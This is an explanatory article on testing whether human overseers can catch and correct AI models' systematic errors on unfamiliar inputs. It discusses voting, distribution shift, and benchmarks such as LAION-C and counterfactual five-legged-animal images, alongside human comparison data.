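# Measuring whether people can correct an AI model's systematic errors on unfamiliar inputs

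## What is being measured, and why it is hard

Human oversight of an AI model means that a person checks what the model produces and can change it. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Many organisations also rely on it where no law requires it. Whether the person catches the model's mistakes has to be tested. This is hardest with inputs unlike anything the model learned from, because the model can repeat one mistake across many of them. A single picture can introduce the terms and most of the difficulties.

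A vision language model takes an image and a written question and replies in words. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed models of that year pictures such as a dog with five legs and asked, "How many legs does this animal have?" The models mostly gave the familiar number, which for the dog is four. The same pictures can test human oversight instead of the model's vision if a person looks at the picture, sees the model's "four", and then gives a final answer.

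### The terms

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data a model learned from, so the same picture can be OOD for one model and not for another. The five-legged dog is OOD for a model if its training images contain nothing like it. Researchers once used blurred photographs as unfamiliar test images for models trained on ImageNet, a curated collection of photographs. Later models learned from huge web collections that already contain blur, as *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out, so a high score on blurred images may only mean that the test was not new. Pictures of five-legged animals could also stop being OOD for future models once enough of them circulate on the web and enter training data.

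The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is also used loosely. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise the standard usage, which covers any difference between two distributions, and separate four kinds of data that share the name. They worry that people will report progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. For example, researchers with a finding about the dog with the added leg would still have to show that it extends to blurred dogs or drawings of dogs.

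Ground truth is the correct answer against which researchers score a response, here "five". It is based on a deliberate edit that added the leg and on human review. Vo and colleagues had people inspect every generated image and reject those that were low quality or debatable. This review makes the scoring fair, but it also removes pictures that people find hard to read, so people will probably do somewhat better on the test than they would on pictures they encounter in practice.

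A systematic error is a mistake that a model makes repeatedly, in the same direction, on inputs that share a feature. For example, a model makes a systematic error if it counts four legs on a five-legged dog, horse, cow and fox, but not if it makes that mistake on only one dog.

An overseer is a person who checks a model's output and may change it. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly, to include staff who follow a system's behaviour over weeks and interventions such as halting or retraining it. The dog example involves only the narrowest case, one person and one output. Detection is noticing that the output is wrong, and correction is replacing it with the right one. An overseer who crosses out "four" and writes "six", which is also wrong, has detected the error without correcting it. When the answer form has only two options, detecting an error also corrects it, because rejecting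 one option means choosing the other.

### Random and systematic error

Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same model can answer "four" on one run and "five" on the next. Metrology, the science of measurement, has established terms for this. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably.

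Random and systematic error also have different reference points, which causes much of the difficulty. The reference for random error is the average of an endless series of repeats, so anyone can estimate the scatter by repeating the measurement. The reference for systematic error is a true value, or an accepted stand-in for one, that someone has to supply from outside. Asking the model about the dog a thousand times will show how much its answers vary, but if it answers "four" every time, the repeats can't show whether the dog has four legs or five.

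The usual remedy for random error is to run the model several times and keep the most common answer, which is called majority voting or self-consistency. This can work even when the model is usually wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "five", on 30 per cent of runs and spreads the other 70 per cent evenly over five wrong numbers, 14 per cent each. With enough runs, "five" will be the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same 30 per cent figure to explain that voting can recover an answer most single runs miss, because the correct runs all agree on one value while the wrong ones are spread over several.

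Now put the whole 70 per cent on "four". The accuracy of a single run has not changed. But a vote over 15 independent runs returns "four" about 95 per cent of the time, and further runs push the figure towards 100. Voting has removed the variation, which in this case consisted of the occasional right answer, and has left the systematic error standing. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, describes the same split: a vote can discard wrong answers that are spread over many values, and it ratifies wrong answers that concentrate on one. He measures the concentration with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random from the runs on one problem, coincide:

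C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If ten wrong answers are all "four", C = 1. If they are spread evenly over five numbers, C = 5 × 2 × 1 / (10 × 9), or about 0.11.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It calls an error self-consistent when the model's answer with randomness switched off and 15 further answers with it switched on all agree in meaning and are wrong. This shows that the model is consistent on one input, but not that the error is systematic in the sense used here, because the model might keep getting this dog wrong for some accidental reason, such as a shadow that merges two legs. Evidence of a systematic error has to come from many animals that have nothing in common except the added leg.

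Polling several different models instead of polling one model several times helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) expresses the gain from voting over m samples as a factor f(ρ, m) that multiplies the error rate at the decisive points of an answer, where ρ is the correlation between the samples' errors. When ρ = 1, the factor is 1 and voting does not reduce the error rate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to polls across models. If the models share an attractive wrong answer, consensus cannot remove it, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

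The JCGM also notes that one can compensate for a systematic error once it is known. This helps less in the dog example, because a programmer would have to look at the pictures to find out which ones show an extra leg before adding one to each wrong "four". An overseer might be worth having to do that checking.

### Shifts that keep the right answer and shifts that change it

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but p(y|x), the probability that y is the right answer for input x, stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

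In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. For example, a veterinary register might switch from recording every visible leg to recording only legs that bear weight. It still receives the same kinds of pictures, but the correct entry for a dog whose fifth leg hangs in the air changes from "five" to "four".

Hodge and colleagues also distinguish label shift, in which the distribution of labels changes but the inputs for each label look the same as before. Usage also varies here. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the appearance of classes that were absent in training, so it helps to check an author's definition before comparing results.

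Researchers intend the five-legged dog as a covariate shift, in which the animal is unusual but the rule for answering is still to count the legs in the picture. However, the model's training data may never have fixed that rule. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that where new inputs lie outside the range of the training data, the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value, because the training data leave p(y|x) arbitrary there. If every animal in the training data had the normal number of legs, then "count the legs you see" and "recall the number for the species" would fit every example equally well. One could not tell from the data alone which rule holds for a fifth leg, or whether the rule had changed.

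The researchers therefore have to set the rule through the question's wording. "How many legs does this animal have?" refers to the animal in the picture. If they instead asked "How many legs does a dog have?", "four" would be correct, and the overseer who changed it to "five" would be wrong.

Under a covariate shift, an overseer can correct the model's answer by examining the input, but under a concept shift they must also know the new rule. An overseer who doesn't know it will approve the outdated answer however carefully they look. If a study mixes the two kinds of shift, researchers cannot tell whether overseers missed errors because they lacked information or because they weren't paying attention.

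### A chain of five links

A study can show that people can correct a model's systematic errors on unfamiliar inputs only if it establishes that the inputs are new to the model, that the model errs on them consistently, that people working alone do better than the model, that they notice the errors when shown the model's answers, and that they replace the wrong answers with right ones. A study can fail to establish any of these, and each failure weakens the conclusion in a different way.

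If the five-legged dog is not new to the model, a correct answer of "five" may come from memory, and a wrong answer of "four" may be an ordinary counting error of the kind the model also makes on familiar pictures. In both cases the study has measured performance on familiar material, so it supports no claim about unfamiliar inputs. Researchers also cannot tell whether an input is new from the model's confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs cannot be expected to recognise that an image is neither, and may misclassify it with confidence. A model can also be right about an input it has never seen, so a study needs separate evidence that the input is new and that the model gets it wrong.

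If the model's errors are inconsistent, running it a few more times and taking a vote may do the overseer's work at lower cost. The overseer's task also changes, because some inconsistent errors will be answers like "eleven", which look odd even to someone who has barely glanced at the dog. "Four" is harder to notice as an error because it is the answer most people expect.

The third link concerns how people answer without the model. If people working alone also answer "four", perhaps because they glance at the dog and fill in the rest, they share the model's error and cannot correct it. Without collecting unaided answers, a study cannot distinguish this from the case in which people saw five legs but deferred to the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases by the person's initial decision, the AI's advice and the final decision. Someone who changes from "five" to "four" after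 seeing the model's "four" has relied on it too much. If their first answer was already "four", keeping it doesn't show whether they rely on the model, because there was no disagreement to resolve.

People who could answer correctly on their own may still miss a model's error. A person who would count the legs on a blank form may not count them when the form already reads "four". When this happens, errors pass through even though the organisation has a competent reviewer and a signature on every case. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control when the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. Tests of detection also include pictures that the model gets right, because an overseer who objects to every answer would catch every error without being able to tell right answers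 from wrong ones.

The last link, fixing the error, is easy to overlook, but it does not always follow from noticing the error. *EduPanel* (2026), a study in which experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, has the heading "Detection does not imply revision". The overseer may distrust their own count, lack the authority to overrule the model, or miscount and write "six". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people both to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Without this fifth link, detection may still prevent the harm if an objection stops the process, but it achieves nothing if the answer goes out regardless.

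People who can find the right answer on their own can still fail to correct a model, as some invented figures illustrate. A model answers "four" on 100 pictures of five-legged animals. People working alone count five legs on 95 of them. Comparable people who are shown the model's answers object to 60 and write "five" on 50. Reporting only the 95 would make people look like nearly perfect safeguards, but the 50 alone would not show whether they miscounted the legs, deferred to the model or doubted its answer without correcting it. Each of those problems calls for a different remedy.

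### Why high average accuracy settles none of the links

If a model counts the legs in 1,000 pictures of animals, answers "four" on the 20 that show a five-legged animal, and is right on the rest, its accuracy is 98 per cent. A model that makes 20 unrelated errors across the whole set has the same accuracy but no systematic error. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the first model had seen five-legged animals in training, because it would be 98 per cent either way. People who score 98 per cent without the model's help might fail on the same 20 pictures as the model or on 20 others.

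Overall accuracy also does not show whether an overseer has corrected the model's errors. An overseer who accepts every answer from the first model scores 98 per cent and has corrected nothing. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who merely comply with an accurate system will do well without relying on it appropriately. Another overseer might correct the answers for all 20 five-legged animals but miscount 20 ordinary ones and change those answers from right to wrong, which also gives 98 per cent. To tell these two overseers apart, evaluators have to score the 20 pictures of five-legged animals separately from the other 980 and compare the final answers with the model's.

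## Building inputs that are new to the model and still readable by people

To score unfamiliar inputs separately from familiar ones, evaluators need inputs that are unlike the model's training data but that still let a person work out the right answer. Damaging a photograph can make it unfamiliar, but damage that confuses a model can also remove the information a person would need to correct it. A picture of a five-legged dog avoids this problem because it stays sharp, but people have to inspect every such picture. Damaging photographs takes less work, because a short program can process thousands of them without anyone looking at them.

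### Distorted photographs

A distorted photograph keeps its original label, so the researchers don't have to relabel it. If the original shows a boat, the right answer for the blurred version is still "boat". This makes distortion a covariate shift, at least as long as some trace of the boat remains.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C, which was for years the standard test of how well models handle distorted images. They applied 15 algorithms to each photograph in ImageNet's validation set, drawn from four families: noise, blur, weather and digital faults. Each algorithm imitates something that goes wrong with real pictures. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a photograph taken in low light, motion blur resembles the effect of a moving camera, and frost resembles ice crystals on a lens.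 Every algorithm has five levels of severity, which gives 75 distorted versions of each photograph.

Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates on the two are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors on a corruption by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the tested network's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. ResNet-50, a later network, averaged 76.7 per cent over the 15 corruptions, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

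The test also depends on a rule about training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions and ask anyone who does so to declare it, but allow any other training data. The rule was easy to follow with ImageNet, where blur and noise entered the training data only if someone added them, but images scraped from the web already include blurred ones. Li and colleagues, who built LAION-C as a replacement, searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related concepts. They easily found similar images for all four families of corruption.

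A web-trained model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it has trained on similar images. The case against ImageNet-C rests largely on work by Li and colleagues, who were offering a replacement. Still, it is hard to dispute their main premise that the web contains many blurred and heavily compressed pictures.

### How LAION-C works

Any fault that occurs naturally in photographs will also occur on the web, so Li and colleagues gave up realism. They looked for distortions so artificial that even a huge web collection would rarely contain them, and chose six.

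| Distortion | What the program does | Change from level 1 to level 5 | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar average colour | Tile size rises from 4 to 28 | Edges and texture, so the viewer has to take in the image as a whole |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and offsets the colour channels | From 4 regions shifted by 8% of the image width to 20 regions shifted by 200% | Texture and overall layout |
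| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image as short line segments in the local average colour | From 224 vertical sections to 60 | Contours and local detail, while the colours survive |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | From 150 shapes to 1,000, hiding 62% to 93% of the object | The visible outline, which the viewer has to complete, and the mix of colours |
| Stickers | Pastes in small patches from other photographs at random | From 100 patches to 1,200, hiding 66% to 92% of the object | The object's features, with misleading ones added |
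| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the cells of a 14 × 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern | From ±50 to between ±150 and ±255 | Local brightness, so the viewer has to adjust from cell to cell |

Li and colleagues tuned the five levels so that accuracy falls gradually from near-perfect to chance. They set the highest level where either people or a mid-sized vision model (ViT-B) could only guess. Where people reached that point first, the level 5 images are useless for studying correction, even if they distinguish well between models.

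The photographs come from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, too many for people to choose among quickly. Li and colleagues therefore merged 285 of them into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat, chair and tool. Random guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. They removed by hand any photographs that showed objects from two classes or required specific cultural knowledge. Each class has 273 photographs, enough to make a difference of three percentage points between two models statistically significant. Applying six distortions at five levels each produces 131,040 images.

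### Is LAION-C really unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. Their search of LAION-400M found many images that look like those in ImageNet-C. Failing to find lookalikes for LAION-C would be weaker evidence, because nobody can inspect hundreds of millions of images by eye.

The models' scores level off on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes as LAION-C, while on LAION-C they are lower and vary widely. Low scores alone don't show whether a test is hard because the inputs are new or because the distortion has destroyed the information.

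The remaining evidence is a distance between sets of images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To calculate it, researchers run both sets through a trained network, record the numerical features that the network computes for each image, and compare the means and covariances of those features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean feature vectors of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same means and covariances have a distance of zero. Li and colleagues found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. These results support the ranking of the two tests, but they don't show that any particular image is new, because the distance describes whole sets and has no threshold above which a set counts as unfamiliar.

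To test whether LAION-C could be solved at all, Li and colleagues took a large web-trained model and trained it further on more than 336,000 photographs with the same distortions. Their results help to show whether a distortion is hard because it is new to the model or because it destroys information. Accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent on Vertical Lines and from 69.8 to 96.8 per cent on Glitched, so most of the information was evidently still in those images and the model had lacked practice. At the strongest level of Mosaic, accuracy rose only from 14.7 to 47.7 per cent, which suggests that much of the information there was gone. The paper's tables contradict each other on Geometric Shapes and Stickers, so this argument is safe only for the other four distortions. It also concerns only what a network can extract, and Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained model relied on features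 that people don't use.

Comparisons with LAION are less informative about models whose training data is secret. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses other models to find objects that are likely to be unfamiliar in undamaged public images. Several contrastive models score how well a description fits an image. A low score for an object that is present suggests that it is marginal to the scene or has an unusual form, and Lin and colleagues reason that models get little practice with such objects in training. Image-object pairs that all the scoring models flag go into a hard set, pairs on which the models disagree go into a simple set, and people then check the selection. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard.

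This approach suits oversight research in one respect, because the pictures are undamaged. But it selects items that some models handle badly, then finds that other models handle them badly too. Lin and colleagues anticipate this problem and give separate evidence that the items are new, including negligible overlap in meaning with open models' training data. For closed models, the items' novelty remains an inference.

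### Do people know better on strange inputs?

Human oversight of unfamiliar inputs usually rests on the assumption that people handle such inputs better than models do. Hendrycks and Dietterich made this assumption in 2019, when they wrote that people generalise quite well to new corruptions, such as new Instagram filters. Li and colleagues tested the assumption in a laboratory.

Twenty students took part, and one was excluded for reporting extreme tiredness. The other 19 sat in a darkened cabin with their chins on a rest. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. After a warm-up with different distortions, each person classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials. The images came in two runs of 300 with one distortion per run, so each person seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, and each distortion's result comes from about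 six people.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels. The "best vision model" is whichever of 16 image classifiers scored highest on each distortion. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models from 2024.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
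| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people. The two perform similarly on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, though people beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. On the other three distortions, the best models are far ahead. On Luminance Checkerboard, for example, replacing the best model's answers with an average participant's would have cut accuracy from about 99 per cent to 53.

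So the strangeness of an input is not in itself a reason to trust the person over the model. People can still contribute, because an organisation has to oversee the model it uses, which may not be the best one for that distortion. On Glitched images, the average person scored 71.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 46.2. If both had answered the same images, the person would have been right and the model wrong on at least 24.8 per cent of them, or 46 per cent of the model's errors, even if the person also got every image right that the model did. This bound is approximate, because the people and the model saw different samples, and it doesn't carry over to later models. When the model is more accurate than the person, averages give no such lower bound. People might then be right on many of the model's errors or on none, although Li and colleagues did find that people and models tend to err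 on different images.

Models' answers can also be hard to check on the distortions where models outperform people. At the highest level of Stickers, the patches hide nearly all of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models that still answer correctly use the visible strips of background. A person looking for the object can't confirm such an answer and can only guess whether to approve or reject it.

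The experiment leaves much of an overseer's situation untested. Someone who checks an insurance photograph can usually look for longer than 2.5 seconds, enlarge it, read the accompanying file or ask a colleague. The fixed list of 16 classes helps people by narrowing the possible answers, but it doesn't let them reply "I can't tell" or "none of these", which may be the most useful thing an overseer can say. Participants also never saw a model's answer, so the results cover only what people can do alone.

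### An older image set with shorter viewing

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) introduced a larger human data set, called modelvshuman. It has 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated photographs and photographs with noise or low contrast. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials, again with 16 classes. The best of 52 models did better than people on 12 of the sets. People did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all five, the overall shape survives while fine texture is missing or misleading. But this is also true of photographs repainted in the style of another picture, and the models did better on those, so shape can't be the whole explanation.

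Participants saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern. Geirhos and colleagues did this to make the comparison with the networks fair, because most of the networks process an image in a single pass and a longer look would let the brain process it repeatedly. They acknowledge that people might do better with more time. The results are therefore a poor estimate of what an overseer with more time could do.

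The set does have an advantage over LAION-C, because several people saw exactly the same images, whereas each LAION-C image has a single human answer. Researchers can therefore tell an image that nobody can read from one that a single participant misread. This partly explains why the data remain in use. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026), for example, still takes a human reference value from the set. However, some of the images are now less novel to models. Geirhos and colleagues designed them to be unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet, but thought CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web images, had probably had more exposure to conditions such as greyscale and low contrast.

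### Measuring how readable an input is

The severity settings of different distortions have no common unit, so a blur setting of 5 can't be compared directly with a noise setting of 0.2. Dividing by AlexNet's errors ties the scale to the peculiarities of one old network. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) base their scale on human performance instead. They built it to compare models' errors with people's at matched difficulty, and it also shows which images an overseer could read.

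The result, which Xu and colleagues call an "OOD score", measures how hard a condition is for people, not how far it is from a model's training data. A sharp photograph of a five-legged dog could be new to the model but would probably score close to zero, because people can read it easily. A study of oversight therefore needs evidence that its inputs are new to the model as well as this score.

The calculation uses 14 of the modelvshuman image sets. A condition is one distortion at one level, with four people in each. Most people do well on undistorted images, so their accuracies bunch together just below 100 per cent, and a difference of ten points doesn't mean the same thing there as in the middle of the range. Xu and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy a into a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of being right:

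logit(a) = ln[a / (1 − a)]

A fall from 90 to 80 per cent, which doubles the errors, lowers the logit by 0.81. A fall from 55 to 45 per cent lowers it by only 0.40. They then calculate Glass's Δ, a standard measure of the size of an effect:

Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images

The denominator uses only the spread on the undistorted images. If it also included the spread on the distorted ones, a distortion would get a milder score merely because people differed widely on it.

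For the 28 human results on undistorted images, the mean logit is 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89 per cent, and the standard deviation is 0.28. Suppose that four people score 80, 75, 75 and 70 per cent on some blurred condition. Their logits are 1.39, 1.10, 1.10 and 0.85, with a mean of 1.11, so

Δ = (1.11 − 2.14) / 0.28 ≈ −3.7

With the blur, people perform 3.7 standard deviations below their normal level. If they were guessing among 16 classes, the logit would be ln(1/15), or −2.71, and Δ would be about −17.3.

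Xu and colleagues didn't set the boundaries between easy and hard by hand. They fitted a mixture of bell curves to all the scores, and two standard criteria for choosing the number of curves both favoured four. They treat these as four regimes:

- Reference: undistorted or lightly distorted images, on which people perform about as usual.
- Near-OOD: images on which accuracy falls moderately.
- Far-OOD: a transitional range in which accuracy falls at different rates for different distortions. This group is the least compact, probably because few conditions fall into it.
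- Extreme-OOD: images on which people are at chance.

Conditions that look quite different can have similar values on the scale. For example, a particular level of blur lowers human performance about as much as a particular level of high-pass filtering, which leaves little except fine edges.

In the extreme regime, people can't identify the images well enough to correct the model. They might distrust the model's answer and object to it, but their own answer would be right only about once in 16 times. If a study included such images, many errors would go uncorrected, and researchers might blame inattention or deference when the cause was an unreadable picture. This is a practical risk, because people were not reliably above chance in 11 of the 65 distorted conditions that Xu and colleagues tested. Xu and colleagues leave the extreme regime out of their own model comparisons because agreement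 between two guessers is uninformative. A test of correction should mainly use images from the near and far regimes, along with clear pictures of unfamiliar content, such as the five-legged dog.

The regimes have limits as a guide for oversight. They are based on four people per condition who saw each image for 200 milliseconds, so a condition classed as extreme might be readable for someone with a minute to look. They also describe averages over many images, so a condition in the near regime can still contain images that nobody can identify. Researchers can address both problems by measuring unaided accuracy again on their own images, with the viewing time that overseers will have.

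### Text and tables

Distortion works less well outside images. If a program changes words in a contract or adds random amounts to a patient's blood pressure, it may change the right answer as well as the input. With text and tables, researchers can instead leave the cases intact, keep every case from one group, period or topic out of the training data, and test the model on those cases. A hospital model might train on all hospitals except one, a credit model on loans made before 2020, and a model that classifies product reviews on reviews of everything except books. Experimenters have also used held-out groups to study how people respond to a model's advice.

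Removing a group completely from the training data takes some care, because the same patient may appear in the records of two hospitals, and a news report about a held-out topic may have a near-identical copy under another heading. If such cases remain, the test is easier than it appears.

As with low scores on LAION-C, a drop in accuracy on the held-out cases doesn't prove that novelty caused it. Suppose a lender trains a model on applicants aged 25 and over. The model predicts repayment correctly for 85 per cent of new applicants in that age range and 70 per cent of younger ones. Younger applicants may be harder to predict, perhaps because they have short credit histories. The lender can check by training a second model on a data set of the same size that includes some younger applicants, then testing both models on the same younger people. If the second model scores 83 per cent, most of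 the gap came from the lack of younger applicants in the first model's training data, but if it scores 71 per cent, novelty explains very little of the gap.

Splitting by period also risks introducing a concept shift. After a sharp rise in interest rates, for example, an applicant with the same income and debts may no longer be able to repay.

Outside evaluators usually can't hold out a topic from a large language model's training, because the developer has already finished training it. They can instead use documents written after the training data ends, or private documents that were never online. But a recent date is weak evidence that a document is new to the model, since an insurance contract signed last month may repeat thousands of older ones almost word for word.

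People can still read held-out cases, unlike a photograph covered in stickers, but they may be unable to answer them correctly. A loan officer can understand every entry in an applicant's file and still predict repayment no better than chance. If half of the applicants repay, the equivalent of the extreme regime is an unaided accuracy of about 50 per cent. Researchers can detect this only by having people judge the held-out cases without the model.

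## Showing that a model's mistakes are systematic

A model's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs may be frequent but unrelated. A lender's model that misjudges 30 per cent of younger applicants could be underrating nearly everyone with a short credit history, or overrating some applicants and underrating others with no common cause. Researchers tell these cases apart by repeating and varying the inputs and checking whether the same error recurs.

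Running a model repeatedly on one picture can't show whether its mistake is systematic. Researchers also change things that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the size of the picture or the wording of the question, and test other pictures that share the feature they suspect is causing the mistake.

Testing other models doesn't show whether an error is systematic in the model being studied, because an error can be systematic in one model and absent from all the others. If many models share the error, the cause is probably something their developers have in common, such as web data.

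The most informative check is whether the model gives the wrong answer that researchers predicted before the test. They predict the answer of a model that relies on familiarity, which for the five-legged dog is "four". A model that just counts badly should also sometimes answer "three" or "six". This check doesn't work on LAION-C, because a boat covered in stickers doesn't suggest any particular wrong class. It is imperfect even for the dog, since a model that misses one leg will also answer "four". A giraffe with five heads is a better test, because a model that relies on familiarity would answer "one", while a model that is off by one would answer "four" or "six".

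### Familiar things with one feature changed

Vo and colleagues made seven sets of counterfactual images, which show a familiar thing with one feature changed. The sets cover animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. For the animals, they asked a language model to list 100 well-known species, had an image generator draw each one from the side, and then told the generator to add a leg. After discarding poor results by hand, they had 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also used image generators to alter the logos, and drew the other five sets with ordinary code, with changes such as an extra stripe on a flag or a missing row on a chessboard.

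Five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI first answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, they answered 17.05 per cent of the counting questions correctly, and 2.12 per cent of those about animals. The 17.05 per cent average slightly overstates their accuracy on altered images, because the illusion set also includes original illusions, on which the models did much better. Excluding those originals lowers the average to about 13 per cent.

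The models also answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They were right on all the originals and on 25.11 per cent of the altered versions. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the models were biased towards the wrong answer on the altered versions. This bias may not come from familiarity, because a model that says "yes" to everything would also get every original right and every altered image wrong. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) left out yes-or-no questions because vision language models tend to say "yes".

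The counting questions avoid that problem. On these, 75.70 per cent of answers matched the familiar case and 82.95 per cent were wrong, so the familiar answer made up about 91 per cent of the errors. The illusions raise this share slightly because they allow only one wrong answer, but it is still about 90 per cent without them.

Two of the models rarely changed their answers when Vo and colleagues ran them five times. On average, they gave their most common answer to a question on 92.79 per cent of runs. An average run was right on 17.89 per cent of the questions, and at least one of the five runs was right on 26.55 per cent. Tripling the width of the images raised accuracy by less than three percentage points.

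Models from other developers also made this error. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 14.06 per cent accuracy. But three models trained to point at objects averaged 36.02 per cent, and the smallest, Moondream-2B, counted the animals' legs correctly 74.36 per cent of the time. The error was therefore common among general-purpose models of 2025, but training could reduce it.

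Vo and colleagues tested whether the image-processing part of a small open model captures an animal's extra leg. They trained a simple classifier on that part's output, and it told five-legged mammals from four-legged ones with 95.26 per cent accuracy. The complete model answered "four" for 99.43 per cent of the five-legged animals, so it lost or overrode the information at a later stage. But the classifier was trained on more than 5,000 such pictures, so its score doesn't show that the model could have used the information without similar training.

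People could see the extra legs if they had enough time. Seventy-eight volunteers each counted legs in ten pictures, half of them altered. Those who saw each picture for two seconds were right on 93.75 per cent of the altered ones, and those who saw it for 0.2 seconds were right on 50 per cent (45 of 90 answers). Of the 45 wrong answers in the second group, 31 gave the animal's usual number of legs. People who only glance at the animal evidently make the same mistake as the models.

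### CounterCount

A model can fail on a counterfactual image because it relies on the familiar number or because it can't count. Alzahrani and colleagues tried to separate these causes by using mostly small counts, which models handle best. Their set contains 554 pairs of images in 17 categories, from mammals to currency symbols. An image generator first drew an ordinary picture, then changed the number of one part while keeping the background, lighting and viewpoint. The altered images include a car with six wheels, a gecko with one leg and a unicorn with four horns. People checked every pair and had the generator redo those that failed.

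The test covered 16 models, all with step-by-step reasoning switched off: 14 open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Each question offered four answers: the number in the picture, the familiar ("canonical") number and two others. Mean accuracy was 91.6 per cent on ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on altered ones, and every model did worse on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but only 47.5 per cent on altered ones, compared with 64.6 per cent for Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google.

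Since recall alone can produce the right answers on ordinary pictures, the distribution of errors on the altered ones is more revealing. The models gave the canonical number in 39.1 per cent of their answers and one of the two other wrong numbers in 11.4 per cent:

share of errors on the canonical number = 39.1 / (39.1 + 11.4) = 39.1 / 50.5 ≈ 77%

If the models had spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options, the canonical number would have made up 33 per cent of the errors. The list of options might have suggested that number, so in a second version the models had to supply a number themselves. They were right 46.8 per cent of the time and gave the canonical number 39.3 per cent of the time, so it made up about 74 per cent of their errors (39.3 / 53.2).

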